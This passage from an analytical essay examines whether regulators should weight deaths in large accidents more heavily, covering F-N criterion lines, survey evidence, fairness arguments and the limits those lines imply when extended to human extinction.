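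Sunstein himself disagreed with that attitude. He compared three problems, each with 200 expected deaths: 200 certain deaths, an even chance of 400, and a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million. He wanted the government to deal with the third problem first, because he thought losing 200 million people was far more than a million times worse than losing 200. He also feared that it might get the lowest priority in practice, since people often neglect unlikely disasters.

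In 2019 the psychologists Schubert, Caviola and Faber asked people to compare a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity with one that kills everyone. The answers do not yield an exponent, because they asked which outcomes were worse, not how much rarer the larger catastrophe would have to be to make up for its size. Abrahamsson and Johansson's curves do yield an exponent, but they end at 1,000 deaths, so applying them to a larger accident is extrapolation.

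### Accidents as signals

If most people do not mind one large accident more than many small ones with the same expected deaths, something else must explain why disasters cause such alarm. Slovic and colleagues proposed that an accident matters partly as a signal of future trouble. Its effect on society depends on what people learn from it about the risks they still face, which may have little to do with the number of deaths.

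Suppose a country has 100 storage tanks of a new type, and a burst would normally kill 30 people. Engineers are 90% confident that each tank bursts once in a million years, but they allow a 10% chance that the design is flawed and that each bursts once in 1,000 years. They therefore expect about 0.3 deaths a year from all the tanks. If one tank then bursts, the engineers should be about 99% sure that the design is flawed, because a flawed design makes a burst a thousand times more likely. Expected deaths rise to about 3 a year, even if the tank burst at night in an empty yard and killed nobody.

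A car crash in which 30 people die does not have this effect, because engineers know the frequency of car crashes from a vast number of cases and one more hardly changes their estimate. The usual example of a signal is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, which killed nobody at the time but led to stricter rules and large costs for the American nuclear industry. Rheinberger and Treich report a similar effect in China, where people living near a nuclear plant thought an accident there much more likely after Fukushima in 2011, although the plant had not changed.

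The signal account would also explain part of the survey results. Surveys that state how often each accident happens already give respondents the information that a real disaster would reveal. If so, aversion should be weak in questions about roads, where the stated frequencies are believable, and stronger in questions about nuclear power, where people may doubt them. Rheinberger and Itaoka's team found this pattern, but the two hazards differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

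Slovic and colleagues concluded that there was too little justification for using any function of the number of deaths to measure an accident's effect on society. The objection applies to neutral functions as well as averse ones, because an accident that kills nobody, such as Three Mile Island, has a badness of zero whatever the exponent. Minimising expected disutility, as Evans and Verlander recommended, does not solve this problem if the disutility depends only on the death toll. Slovic and colleagues wanted analysts to model the events that an accident was likely to set off, such as new rules, closures and lost trust. Høj later reached a similar conclusion because a steep exponent implies implausible sums of money.

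A regulator might answer that the death toll is still a useful substitute, because engineers can estimate before a plant opens how many people a gas cloud would kill, but they can hardly forecast how the country would react. Large accidents are also supposed to be very rare, so when one happens it is strong evidence that someone's calculation was wrong. If a plant's owner had calculated that an accident with 100 deaths would happen once in 10 million years, and one happened in the third year, few people would believe the figures for similar plants.

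But this argument supports extra weight only where the calculations are uncertain, and it doesn't support a fixed exponent. An LPG tank at a filling station is a familiar hazard, and engineers would learn less from a fireball there than from a burst at the first plant of a new kind. Yet the Dutch orientation value squared the number of deaths in both cases.

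## Is there a moral reason to count deaths in a large accident more heavily?

Surveys can show that most people do not want extra weight for large accidents, but not whether those people are right. A regulator might still have a moral reason to add the weight, for instance because a disaster harms survivors in ways that separate deaths do not. The first argument against it is that someone killed by a gas cloud loses as much as someone killed by a car, and loses no more if 99 neighbours die in the same cloud.

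### Equal deaths and a fixed budget

Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, describes three hazards that each threaten the same 1,000 people and kill one of them a year on average.

- Each person has a separate 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, as people with high cholesterol might.
- There is a 1 in 10 chance that a medicine causes cancer. If it does, each person has a 1 in 100 chance of dying from it.
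- There is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that kills all 1,000 people together.

Each person's chance of dying is 1 in 1,000 in every case, so people who cared only about surviving would pay the same to remove any of these hazards. With an exponent of 2, the disaster has an average badness of 1,000 a year and the separate deaths have a badness of 1. A regulator using that exponent would pay up to 1,000 times as much to remove the disaster, although doing so would make nobody in the group safer than removing the separate risks would.

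Extra spending to prevent large accidents leads to more deaths overall if the money could have saved more lives elsewhere. A hypothetical town has 10 million francs to spend on safety. It can rebuild ten dangerous road junctions, which would prevent five deaths in separate accidents over the next few decades, or reinforce a chlorine store that has a 1 in 100 chance of killing 100 people in the same period.

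| Project | Expected deaths prevented | Badness prevented, α = 1.4 | Badness prevented, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the junctions | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reinforce the store | 1 | 6.3 | 100 |

With any exponent above about 1.35, the town would reinforce the store, and on average four more people would die. Linnerooth-Buyer quotes the psychologist Lichtenstein and her colleagues, who thought that public decision-makers have a moral obligation to save as many lives as possible. Meeting that obligation requires an exponent of exactly 1.

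One reply is that money for safety can rarely be moved from one hazard to another. The chlorine company would pay to reinforce its own store, and if it chose not to, the money would go to its owners or customers and not to the junctions. Britain has never equalised what it spends per life saved. Spackman (2009), in *Review of the J-value literature*, a report for HSE, describes very good value from early measures against mad cow disease and "appalling" value from plants that remove technetium-99 from nuclear waste, which the industry built anyway. Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, objects to any single standard for all sectors. He argues that road safety is bound up with town planning, and workplace safety with labour law, so one calculation for everything would override the way each sector makes decisions.

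These replies weaken the claim that giving large accidents extra weight always leads to more deaths, but they do not show that a death in a cluster is worse than a death alone. Hansson's point would justify different spending on roads and factories without giving large accidents extra weight in either.

Linnerooth-Buyer's more direct answer is that nearly all public spending could have saved lives somewhere, so a government with a duty to save as many as possible would have to drop every programme that did not lengthen life. Governments routinely accept such trade-offs, and a town may spend its 10 million francs on something other than saving lives. But anyone who wants the town to reinforce the store has to say what it would gain in exchange for four lives.

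### Harm beyond the deaths

The most common answer is that a large accident does harm that the same number of deaths spread over small accidents would not. It can leave a school without pupils, close a town's main employer, overwhelm hospitals and destroy people's trust in those responsible for their safety.

Part of this harm belongs in the death toll. Suppose an explosion severely injures 100 people, and doctors could save half of them if the patients arrived one at a time. If the region's hospitals can treat only 20 such patients at once, doctors save ten people and 90 die. An analyst should then use 90 deaths, not 50, in the F-N curve. Raising the exponent as well would count the effect of the overwhelmed hospitals twice.

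A larger accident does not always cause more grief. Rheinberger and Treich recount an example by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a family of four must fly and one of the four available aircraft has an unknown defect and will crash. If each person takes a different aircraft, one is certain to die and the other three will mourn. If they fly together, there is a 1 in 4 chance that all four die, but none of them will be left to mourn the others. Each person's risk is the same either way, and Schelling thought society should encourage them to take the same plane. By contrast, the US President and Vice President fly separately, because losing both at once would leave the government without its leaders. In these cases the extra harm depends on who dies and who depended on them, which cannot be worked out from the number of deaths.

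Høj attached sums of money to the weights, and these can be used to test whether the remaining harm could justify a steep line. At his 7 million francs a death, an accident that kills 100 people has a badness of 70 billion francs with α = 2, compared with 700 million for 100 separate deaths. If indirect harm is the reason for the extra weight, the accident must do about 69 billion francs of harm beyond the deaths. The table gives Høj's figures for α = 2 and the same calculation for the exponent that HSE used in screening.

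| Deaths in the accident | Extra harm in francs, α = 1.4 | Extra harm in francs, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 106 million | 630 million |
| 100 | 3.7 billion | 69 billion |
| 1,000 | 104 billion | nearly 7 trillion |

A nuclear accident that forced people to abandon a region might cause 69 billion francs of damage. A fireball at a filling station, to which the Dutch line also applied α = 2, could hardly cause that much. The figures for α = 1.4 are not absurd for a serious industrial accident.

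An analyst who followed Høj's advice to estimate the indirect harm directly might list, for the chlorine store, the cost of evacuating the town, the months of lost production and the cost of refitting similar stores elsewhere. If these came to 2 billion francs for an accident with 100 deaths, the total including the deaths would be 2.7 billion, which matches an exponent of 1.29. An accident with 1,000 deaths and 20 billion francs of indirect harm would match an exponent of 1.20, although the harm per death is the same. Because no single exponent fits both accidents, a straight criterion line is a poor substitute for estimating the indirect harm.

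Spackman reached a similar view from the government's side. He suggested that closer study of all the costs a hazard can cause, including public spending, might justify safety measures that the expected deaths alone would not. These costs are hard to estimate because nobody can forecast a country's reaction well, and the same is true of the signals that Slovic and colleagues described. A rough estimate is still easier to challenge than an exponent, because critics can question its parts, such as the cost of evacuation, whereas nobody can check an exponent of 2 against anything.

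Large losses can also be harder to bear than small ones. Jongejan argues that when people cannot buy full insurance at a fair price, the cost of living with a risk exceeds the average loss. He concludes that the cost-benefit analyses for Dutch dikes understate the value of protection because they ignore this. Spackman replies that governments in general should normally be neutral towards such risks, unless losses tend to come when the whole economy is doing badly. The two positions are compatible, since a flood can ruin a family but hardly affect the national budget. Jongejan's concern is more about property than the number of deaths, and state compensation would meet it.

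Limited company assets are a further reason to be strict about large accidents. If a firm with assets of 100 million francs kills 100 people, it can pay only a seventh of the 700 million at which their deaths are valued. It would pay in full for a single death, so it has less reason to guard against the large accident. Rheinberger and Treich mention compulsory insurance as a remedy, and a tight limit on large accidents could serve the same purpose. Either would make the firm act as though every death counted once, so this reason for a tighter limit is compatible with α = 1.

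### Keeney's conflict between fairness and small tolls

Keeney (1980) showed in *Equity and Public Risk* that one natural idea of fairness counts against giving extra weight to deaths in large accidents, although fairness might seem to favour it because a disaster can place a heavy burden on one town.

Suppose a toxic cloud reaches two people who have one gas mask. If one of them wears it throughout, the other is sure to die. If they pass it back and forth, each has an independent 50% chance of dying. Expected deaths are 1 in both cases. Passing the mask seems fairer because both have a chance of surviving, but it creates a 1 in 4 chance that both die and a 1 in 4 chance that neither does.

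Now suppose that a regulator judges these outcomes only by the number of deaths, with a badness u(n) and u(0) = 0.

1. If one person keeps the mask, the badness is u(1).
2. If they share it, the average badness is ½ × u(1) + ¼ × u(2).
3. Sharing is better only if u(2) is less than 2 × u(1), so that two deaths together are less than twice as bad as one.

With u(n) = n^α, the last condition requires α to be below 1. A regulator with an exponent of 2 would score the shared mask at 1.5 and the certain death at 1, and so would have to leave one person with no chance of survival. Anyone who always prefers to even out risks, and who looks only at the death toll, cannot also be averse to large tolls. *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott, 1982) introduced the survey question about sacrificing one person to spare 100 people from a 1 in 100 risk to test this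 conflict.

Keeney's result holds for any number of people whose risks are independent. The chance that two people both die is then the product of their separate chances, and if the sum of those chances is fixed, the product is largest when they are equal.

| One person's chance of dying | The other's chance | Chance that both die |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 70% | 30% | 21% |
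| 50% | 50% | 25% |

The conflict depends on the two deaths being independent, however. If the two people tossed a coin for the mask, each would have a 50% chance and exactly one would survive. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, worked out when the conflict can be avoided in this way. In one of their examples, two people have independent chances of dying of 50% and 25%, so both die with a probability of 12.5%. Giving each a 37.5% chance instead can raise that probability to 37.5%, if the two always die together, or cut it to zero, if they never do. In this example, equalizing the risk makes a double death less likely only if the correlation between the two deaths is below about −0.07.

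Regulators can sometimes arrange such a negative correlation. If chlorine tankers have to pass through one of two villages, alternating the route each day halves the risk to the village that would otherwise bear it all, and an accident still kills people in only one village. New technology can have the opposite effect. Bernard and colleagues give the example of a navigation system that evens out the risk between good and bad drivers but has a software fault that could make every car crash on the same day.

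Even with independent risks, the conflict between fairness and avoiding large accidents is small at the scale that concerns regulators. Linnerooth-Buyer compares two people who each have a 50% chance of dying with 1,000 people who each have a 1 in 1,000 chance. Sharing the risk among the thousand raises the greatest possible toll from 2 to 1,000, but the chance of more than two deaths is only about 8%, and the chance of ten or more is roughly 1 in 10 million. If the thousand deaths came from separate causes, an F-N curve would not record them as one accident. A regulator can therefore limit each person's risk for fairness and treat accident size separately. Fairness then requires no particular exponent, and it implies one below 1 only if the regulator tries to express it through the death toll.

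### Fairness before and after the event

Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, distinguished the fairness of how people are exposed to a risk from the fairness of the resulting deaths. Fishburn (1984), in *Equity Axioms for Public Risks*, examined six principles of fairness for a two-person society and worked out which are compatible. Rheinberger and Treich illustrate the disagreement with three situations, each with one expected death.

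| Situation | What happens | Equal chances before? | Equal outcomes after? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed victim | one particular person dies | no | no |
| Coin for one life | a coin decides which of the two dies | yes | no |
| Shared fate | a coin decides whether both live or both die | yes | yes |

John Broome has argued that when not everyone can be saved, a lottery is fairer than picking someone. If only people's chances matter, the fixed victim is the worst case, and the lottery and the shared fate are equally good. The larger toll in the shared fate makes no difference, because each person's chance of dying is 50% in both. Rheinberger and Treich show that this holds for every rule that depends only on individual prospects, so all such rules imply α = 1.

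The economist Marc Fleurbaey judges the outcome after the event. When the coin decides which person dies, someone always ends up far worse off than the other. When both share the same fate, nobody does. He proposed replacing each unequal outcome with the equal level of well-being that would be just as good, and then averaging over the possible outcomes. An example gives life a value of 1 and death a value of 0, and measures inequality with square roots:

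- If one person lives and the other dies, the average of the square roots is ½, and squaring it gives 0.25.
- If a coin decides which of them dies, the result is always 0.25.
- If a coin decides whether both live or both die, the average of 1 and 0 is 0.5.

The shared fate is therefore twice as good, even though it can kill two people at once. The first death lowers the value by 0.75 and the second by only 0.25, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.4.

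The effect almost vanishes when the victims are a small part of the population. By the same formula, an accident that kills 100 people in a village of 200 counts as about 75 single deaths if the regulator compares the victims with the village, and as practically 100 if the regulator compares them with a country of 10 million. The result depends on this choice even though the people outside the village are in no danger. According to Rheinberger and Treich, many scholars regard that dependence as a defect.

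The rule can also go against everyone's interests. Suppose the shared fate gave both people only a 40% chance of surviving, while a coin toss to save one of them gave each a 50% chance. The rule would still favor the shared fate, scoring it 0.4 against 0.25, though both people would prefer the coin toss. Fleurbaey's answer is that each person chooses without knowing who will die, whereas the regulator knows that one person will certainly die under the coin toss and should judge by that. But it is hard to see how equality helps anyone if both die, and a regulator who chose the shared fate would have to explain to each person why their chance of surviving had to fall.

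A formula can also be made averse to large tolls. Rheinberger and Treich describe one by the economists Bommier and Zuber in which, with a suitable setting, the second death is twice as bad as the first. With the opposite setting, the same formula favours large tolls. Aversion can be part of a consistent rule, but the mathematics gives no reason to prefer one setting to the other. The fairness arguments in this literature therefore support an exponent of 1 or slightly less, and a regulator who wants more than 1 needs a different argument.

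### Should a regulator follow the public?

If the public did want extra weight for disasters, a regulator might think that reason enough, because cost-benefit analysis normally treats people as the best judges of their own welfare. Linnerooth-Buyer points out that economists reach neutrality towards large accidents only by assuming that people care about nothing but their chance of survival, and that nobody else would pay to protect them. If people also mind how they die, cost-benefit analysis no longer implies neutrality.

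She gives three reasons not to dismiss public opinion for being inconsistent. Governments do not stop people from buying toothpaste or cars when their reasons are muddled. Experts misjudge risks too. And people may be concerned about something other than the probabilities, such as whether they had any control over the danger. Hansson adds that for someone outside the field, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be a large part of the risk. If that is the worry, the remedy is to assume a higher accident frequency, since the doubt is about how often the accident will happen.

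On the other side, Lichtenstein and her colleagues, who generally favour public involvement, thought that officials could sometimes go against public opinion in good conscience to reach a better decision. In the town with the junctions and the chlorine store, for example, if officials follow a majority that fears the store, that majority gains peace of mind, but people die at the junctions who could have been saved, some of whom may not have shared the fear.

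The answer also depends on what the public dislikes. Linnerooth-Buyer distinguishes an aversion to many deaths from an aversion to having a single chance event decide everyone's fate. People may prefer the risk of driving to the risk of a chemical release because they control the car. Hansson proposes a related right not to be put at risk by others, which should normally give way only when the exposure is in the person's own interest. These concerns about control and rights apply as much to a farmhouse with one resident as to a town of 5,000. They support consultation, compensation and limits on individual risk, but not a higher weight for each additional death.

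Most of the surveys are evidence against aversion, so it is hard to defend a steep line by appealing to public opinion. With the exponent of 0.84 from Rheinberger's road experiment, an accident with 100 deaths would count only as much as 48 accidents with one death each. Suppose the chance of an accident at the chlorine store were 6 in 100 instead of 1 in 100. Reinforcing the store would then prevent six expected deaths, while rebuilding the junctions would prevent five. With that exponent the store would score only 2.9, so the town would rebuild the junctions and lose one more life on average.

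Anyone who rejects that discount because it leads to more deaths must, to be consistent, also reject a premium that leads to more deaths. Rheinberger and Treich conclude that it is unclear whether society is, or should be, averse to catastrophes. A regulator could still defer to a public that understood that the premium would lead to more deaths. If officials told the town that reinforcing the store would mean four more deaths on the roads, and residents still chose it, Linnerooth-Buyer's case for respecting their choice would be much stronger than it is for an exponent that officials set without asking them. None of the surveys in Rheinberger and Treich's review presented the choice this way for a decision that would actually be carried out.

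## What do the lines permit if they are extended to billions of deaths?

The weight per death grows with the size of the accident, so an exponent that makes a moderate difference for a chlorine store makes an enormous difference for an accident that could kill millions. The published criteria stop far below that scale. The Dutch line for plants ends at 1,000 deaths, and HSE's 2001 point gives a value only for 50 deaths. No regulator has endorsed extending either to a million deaths, let alone to everyone alive. The figures below show only what the formulas imply if the lines are extended.

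### From 1,000 deaths to 8 billion

The calculation uses three lines:

- the neutral line through HSE's point, F(N) = 0.01 / N
- a line through the same point with α = 1.4, F(N) = 0.0478 / N^1.4
- the Dutch line for plants, F(N) = 0.001 / N²

The table shows the highest yearly frequency that each line permits. HSE never drew the line with α = 1.4 and used that exponent only in its screening index. At 8 billion deaths, roughly the present world population, the Dutch formula divides 0.001 by 6.4 × 10^19, which gives 1.6 × 10^-23 a year.

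| Deaths (N) | British anchor, α = 1 | British anchor, α = 1.4 | Dutch line, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^-5 | 3.0 × 10^-6 | 10^-9 |
| 1 million | 10^-8 | 1.9 × 10^-10 | 10^-15 |
| 8 billion | 1.25 × 10^-12 | 6.5 × 10^-16 | 1.6 × 10^-23 |

The neutral line allows the death of everyone once in 800 billion years, and the Dutch line once in 64 billion trillion years. Both periods are much longer than the age of the universe, which is about 14 billion years.

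At 1,000 deaths, the neutral line allows a frequency 10,000 times as high as the Dutch line does, and at 8 billion deaths it allows one 80 billion times as high. Most of that gap comes from the difference in slope, and the anchor matters much less. If the neutral line started from 500 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year, as the older British line for ports did, its limit at 8 billion deaths would rise only tenfold.

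The Dutch line allows a hazard that kills one person at a time to cause an average of 0.001 deaths a year. If the line is extended to human extinction, a hazard that could only kill everyone could cause at most an eight-billionth of that, because each death would count as 8 billion single deaths. At the 7 million francs per death that Høj used, and with world output at 100 trillion francs a year, extinction would count as a loss of 560 years of output if α = 1 and about 4.5 trillion years if α = 2.

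### Adding a frequency floor

If the regulator set a floor of 1 in a million a year for all three lines, each line would reach it at a different death toll. At every larger toll, the limit would be higher than it would be without the floor. The value is only an illustration, and is a tenth of the floor in the Australian guideline for existing dams.

| Line | Floor takes over at | Limit at 1,000 deaths | Limit at 1 million deaths | Limit at 8 billion deaths |
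|---|---|---|---|---|
| British anchor, α = 1 | 10,000 deaths | unchanged | 100 times higher | 800,000 times higher |
| British anchor, α = 1.4 | about 2,200 deaths | unchanged | about 5,300 times higher | 1.5 billion times higher |
| Dutch line, α = 2 | 32 deaths | 1,000 times higher | 1 billion times higher | 64 million billion times higher |

With the floor, all three lines allow the same frequency for the two larger accidents, whatever exponent the regulator chose. That frequency amounts to an average of one death a year for a hazard that could kill a million people, and 8,000 a year for one that could kill everyone. Without the floor, the neutral line would allow an average of 0.01 deaths a year in both cases.

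Yet a regulator who looked only at individual risk would not object to the 8,000 expected deaths a year. If an accident kills everyone, each person's chance of dying in it equals its frequency, which here is 1 in a million a year. HSE treats that level as broadly acceptable, and Dutch law allowed homes to be built where the risk was no higher. By TU Delft's figures, a person exposed to that extra risk for life loses about one day of life expectancy. A floor at this level therefore defeats the purpose of societal risk criteria for the accidents that kill the most people.

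The published criteria produce stranger results when applied literally to the largest accidents, a use that neither the Dutch regulator nor HSE intended. The Dutch limit of 1 in a billion a year at 1,000 deaths also covers every larger toll, so a hazard that could kill all 8 billion people could meet it while causing an average of eight deaths a year. HSE's point, without the ALARP duty, would allow an average of 1.6 million deaths a year.

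### Why the end of the curve matters more as α rises

A regulator who adds up weighted harm, as Evans and Verlander recommended, must also decide which accidents to include. The effect of that choice depends on the exponent. Suppose accidents with N or more deaths happen with frequency F(N) = A / N, where A is the frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and an accident with n deaths has a badness of n².

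1. With this badness, the total weighted harm is the sum of F(N) × (2N − 1) over every N.
2. Each N therefore contributes (A / N) × (2N − 1), which is close to 2A however large N is.
3. If the largest accident kills M people, the total is about 2A × M.

The total grows in proportion to the largest toll that the analyst counts. Raising that toll from 1,000 deaths to 8 billion makes the total 8 million times larger, even though accidents below 1,000 deaths are as frequent as before. With smaller exponents, the total is much less sensitive to the largest toll.

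| Exponent in the badness | Total if the curve ends at 1,000 | Total if it ends at 8 billion | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5A | 23A | 3 times |
| 1.4 | 52A | 32,000A | about 600 times |
| 2 | about 2,000A | 16 billion A | 8 million times |

Leaving out the largest accidents causes a modest error with an exponent of 1, but with an exponent of 2, accidents that kill more than 800 million people account for about 95% of the total. There is no record of such accidents, so nearly all of the total would come from the least reliable part of the curve.

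This result assumes that frequencies fall only in proportion to the toll. If they fell with its square, F(N) = A / N², the total with an exponent of 2 would be 13A for a curve that ends at 1,000 deaths and 45A for one that ends at 8 billion. The endpoint matters little only if large accidents become rare at least as fast as their badness grows. Under the Dutch line, an operator must meet such a curve, but the world's hazards need not follow one.

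### Natural extinction rates

The extended limits are easier to judge beside the yearly chance that a natural event kills everyone. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, put an upper bound on that chance from how long humans have survived. If the chance of extinction is a constant μ a year, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. A species would have a 10% chance of lasting that long at an extinction rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, and about a one-in-a-million chance at 1 in 14,000. The researchers concluded that the natural rate is probably below the first figure and almost certainly below the second. The genus *Homo* is about 2 million years old, and a 10% chance of lasting that long corresponds to a rate of 1 in 870,000 a year.

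Only a species that survives can look back on its record, so the record might be long even if the risk were high. The researchers modelled this bias by adding a step, such as the origin of language or science, that humans had to take before anyone could estimate the risk. If the step happens at a constant rate, the bias raises the bounds by less than a factor of two, because a species that survived a high risk would usually have developed science early and would see a short record. The bias becomes severe only if science needs a long and nearly fixed time to develop. The researchers thought this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe.

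The figures are upper bounds, and the true rate could be much lower. *Extinction of the human species* explains that a catastrophe would end the species only if it killed virtually everyone in all the environments where people live and left any survivors unable to sustain themselves. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) took the chance of a 10-kilometre asteroid striking the Earth as 1 in 100 million a year, and reduced it by up to a factof ten to allow for the possibility that people would survive. This gives an extinction rate from asteroids alone of between 10^-9 and 10^-8 a year.

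The neutral line's limit of 1.25 × 10^-12 is 800 to 8,000 times lower than the asteroid figures and nearly a million times lower than the bound of 1 in 870,000. The extended Dutch line's limit is 64 trillion times lower than the smaller asteroid figure.

A limit can reasonably be far below the natural rate. Someone with a life expectancy of 78 years has an average chance of dying of about 1 in 78 a year, and the Dutch limit for homes near a plant is some 13,000 times lower. It restricts the risk one plant may add, because a resident's other risks don't justify adding more. The extended neutral limit is below the natural extinction rate by a broadly similar factor, at least if asteroids are a fair guide to that rate. The extended Dutch line is stricter by many more orders of magnitude.

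Such a limit does raise a question about priorities, because making an activity safer when its risk is already 10^-12 a year would change humanity's prospects by far less than finding and deflecting a few more asteroids. Compliance also can't be checked against humanity's record of survival. That record rules out natural extinction rates above about 1 in 14,000 a year but has no bearing on a new technology, so an operator would have to prove compliance by argument alone.

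The extinction risk from human activities may already exceed the natural rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 led to extinction, the risk in 1962 was more than four times their most cautious bound on the natural rate. They assumed the one-in-1,000 figure, so the comparison illustrates how high a man-made risk could be but does not measure it.

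### Kent's limits for particle colliders

Kent wrote his paper after a dispute about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some people feared that its collisions might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two groups also used the Moon's survival through 4.5 billion years of cosmic-ray strikes to calculate bounds on the risk.

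For the collider's planned ten-year life, Busza and colleagues obtained bounds from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on their assumptions, and Dar and colleagues gave a main bound of 2 in 100 million. In the first version of their paper, Busza and colleagues described bounds of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they removed the phrase and declined to say what limit would be acceptable.

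A bound is an upper limit on the risk, and the true risk may well have been zero. Kent argued that anyone relying on a bound alone should ask whether they would proceed if the risk were really that high. With 6 billion people alive, Dar's main bound allows up to 120 expected deaths. Kent thought no government would have authorised a collider that was certain to kill 120 people, so the bound alone could not justify this one. The leader of the panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

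Kent proposed progressively stricter tests, and he wanted the risk to be far below the figure that each one gives.

| Test | Calculation | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths below one | 1 ÷ 6 billion | 1.6 × 10^-10 for the whole experiment |
| Consistency with British policy on radioactive waste | 1 in a million a year × 5 deaths ÷ 6 billion | about 10^-15 a year |
| The same, with future lives included | the previous limit ÷ 10 million | about 10^-22 a year |

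For the last test, he assumed that 10 billion people would be alive at any time for the next billion years and that each would live for 100 years. That makes 10^17 future lives, about 10 million times the present population. He admitted that the calculation was crude and that it is unclear who bears the loss if future people never exist.

The radioactive waste test is equivalent to a neutral line through an anchor of five deaths at 1 in a million a year, which is 2,000 times stricter than the neutral line through HSE's point. At 8 billion deaths, its limit is 6 × 10^-16 a year, almost the same as the British anchor gives with α = 1.4. The match is a coincidence, but it shows that a strict anchor can lower the limit as much as extra weight on large accidents does. Including future lives, as Kent does, has a similar effect, because a rule that counts every life equally then comes close to the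 extended Dutch line.

His starting point is open to question, however. The British policy limited the risk to the people most exposed to a waste site, a group that Kent says could number from a few to a few hundred. Using 200 deaths in the calculation instead of five would make the resulting limit 40 times higher. If the policy is read purely as a limit on individual risk, it would allow a yearly chance of 1 in a million that everyone dies, which is a billion times higher than Kent's limit. His argument also assumes that regulators should keep expected deaths constant as more people are exposed, which the policy did not state.

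Kent also assumed that N deaths are at least N times as bad as one, citing general principles of risk aversion. Most of the surveys on accidents suggest the opposite. But his argument against the collider's bounds still holds if N deaths are exactly N times as bad as one, because he used extra aversion only to argue that the risk should be even lower.

To the objection that his limits ignored the benefits of physics, he replied that people would reject 120 certain deaths even after considering those benefits, but he accepted that a full comparison might justify a looser limit than 10^-15. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), a legal study of the same dispute, notes that agencies sometimes accept considerably higher risks when they think the benefits outweigh them.

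Some people at Brookhaven and CERN had discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 10^-9 a year. Kent disagreed. He argued that nearly everyone alive will die of natural causes within 120 years, but that this comparison would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year. He added that asteroid strikes may be avoidable. His argument is a reason not to treat risks below the natural rate as automatically acceptable, but it leaves open how far below that rate a limit should be.

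The only threshold that a decision-maker is reported to have used is much looser. Before the first atomic bomb test, scientists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the project, reportedly said later that he would have stopped if the chance had proved greater than three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a chance of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths from a single act. The physicist Hans Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had probably made the figure up, and that it was far too large as an estimate of the risk. The report on the question had argued from established physics that such a reaction was unreasonable to expect, and gave no probability. Still, if Compton meant what he said, he was prepared to take a risk of up to three in a million in wartime.

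### Tonn's limit

Tonn (2009), in *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, derived the acceptable risk of extinction from duties to future people instead of existing safety rules. He used three obligations, which he called fairness, unfinished business and maintaining options, and each gave an acceptable risk of 10^-20 or lower. As a yearly limit, 10^-20 would be 125 million times stricter than the extended neutral line but more than 600 times looser than the extended Dutch line.

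The close agreement between the three criteria gives limited support to the figure, because all of them rest on duties to future generations. A reader who doubts that such duties are strong enough to govern decisions about tiny probabilities would doubt all three results. The figure also can't be compared directly with a regulator's limit for one plant unless it is clear whether it covers a single activity or all causes of extinction together.

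*Preventing the Next Mass Extinction*, a later paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, extended a framework of this kind to other species and proposed a planning horizon of 1,000 years. It concluded that humanity was far from meeting most of the standards but did meet the one for its own extinction, "by chance, not by design". That second conclusion is hard to reconcile with a limit of 10^-20 on all causes. Even at the lower asteroid figure of 10^-9 a year, the chance of extinction by asteroid over 1,000 years is 1 in a million.

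Tonn and Stiefel (2014), in *Human extinction risk and uncertainty*, asked what society should do if estimates show that the risk of extinction exceeds an acceptable threshold. They gave each estimate as a lower and an upper probability over 1,000 years, since nobody can give a single reliable figure. Throughout human history, asteroids alone would have put the total risk from all causes above a limit of 10^-20, and no present policy could bring it below that limit. A limit that low could guide decisions only if it applied to the risk that a new activity adds.

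## Do the reasons for extra weight still hold when a whole civilisation is at stake?

People who defend an exponent above 1 for chemical plants mostly cite the effects of a large accident on survivors. The formula can be applied to 8 billion deaths, but these reasons may not hold at that scale, because a disaster that kills nearly everyone leaves few survivors and extinction leaves none.

### What survivors can lose

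When a gas cloud kills 100 people in a town, nearby hospitals treat the injured and the rest of the country pays for rebuilding. If a disaster kills half of a country, the government and the supply of food and medicine may fail, and many survivors would then die or live much worse lives. If it kills half of humanity, no other country can send help. Up to this point, the indirect harm per death may well grow with the death toll, as an exponent above 1 requires. Beyond it, the indirect harm per death shrinks because fewer people remain to suffer it, and at extinction it is zero.

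In *Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson describes a remote village that has two doctors and would struggle to attract new ones. An even chance that both die seems worse for the village than the certain death of one, although the expected number of deaths is the same. This is because losing both doctors would leave the patients without care. That reason depends on there being survivors, so it would not apply if the whole village died with its doctors.

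There is also a ceiling on the harm that living people can suffer.

1. Assume that no survivor loses more than a person who dies.
2. The 8 billion people now alive can then lose at most 8 billion lives between them, whether by death, hunger or grief.
3. So if an accident kills N people, the weight per death cannot exceed 8 billion ÷ N.

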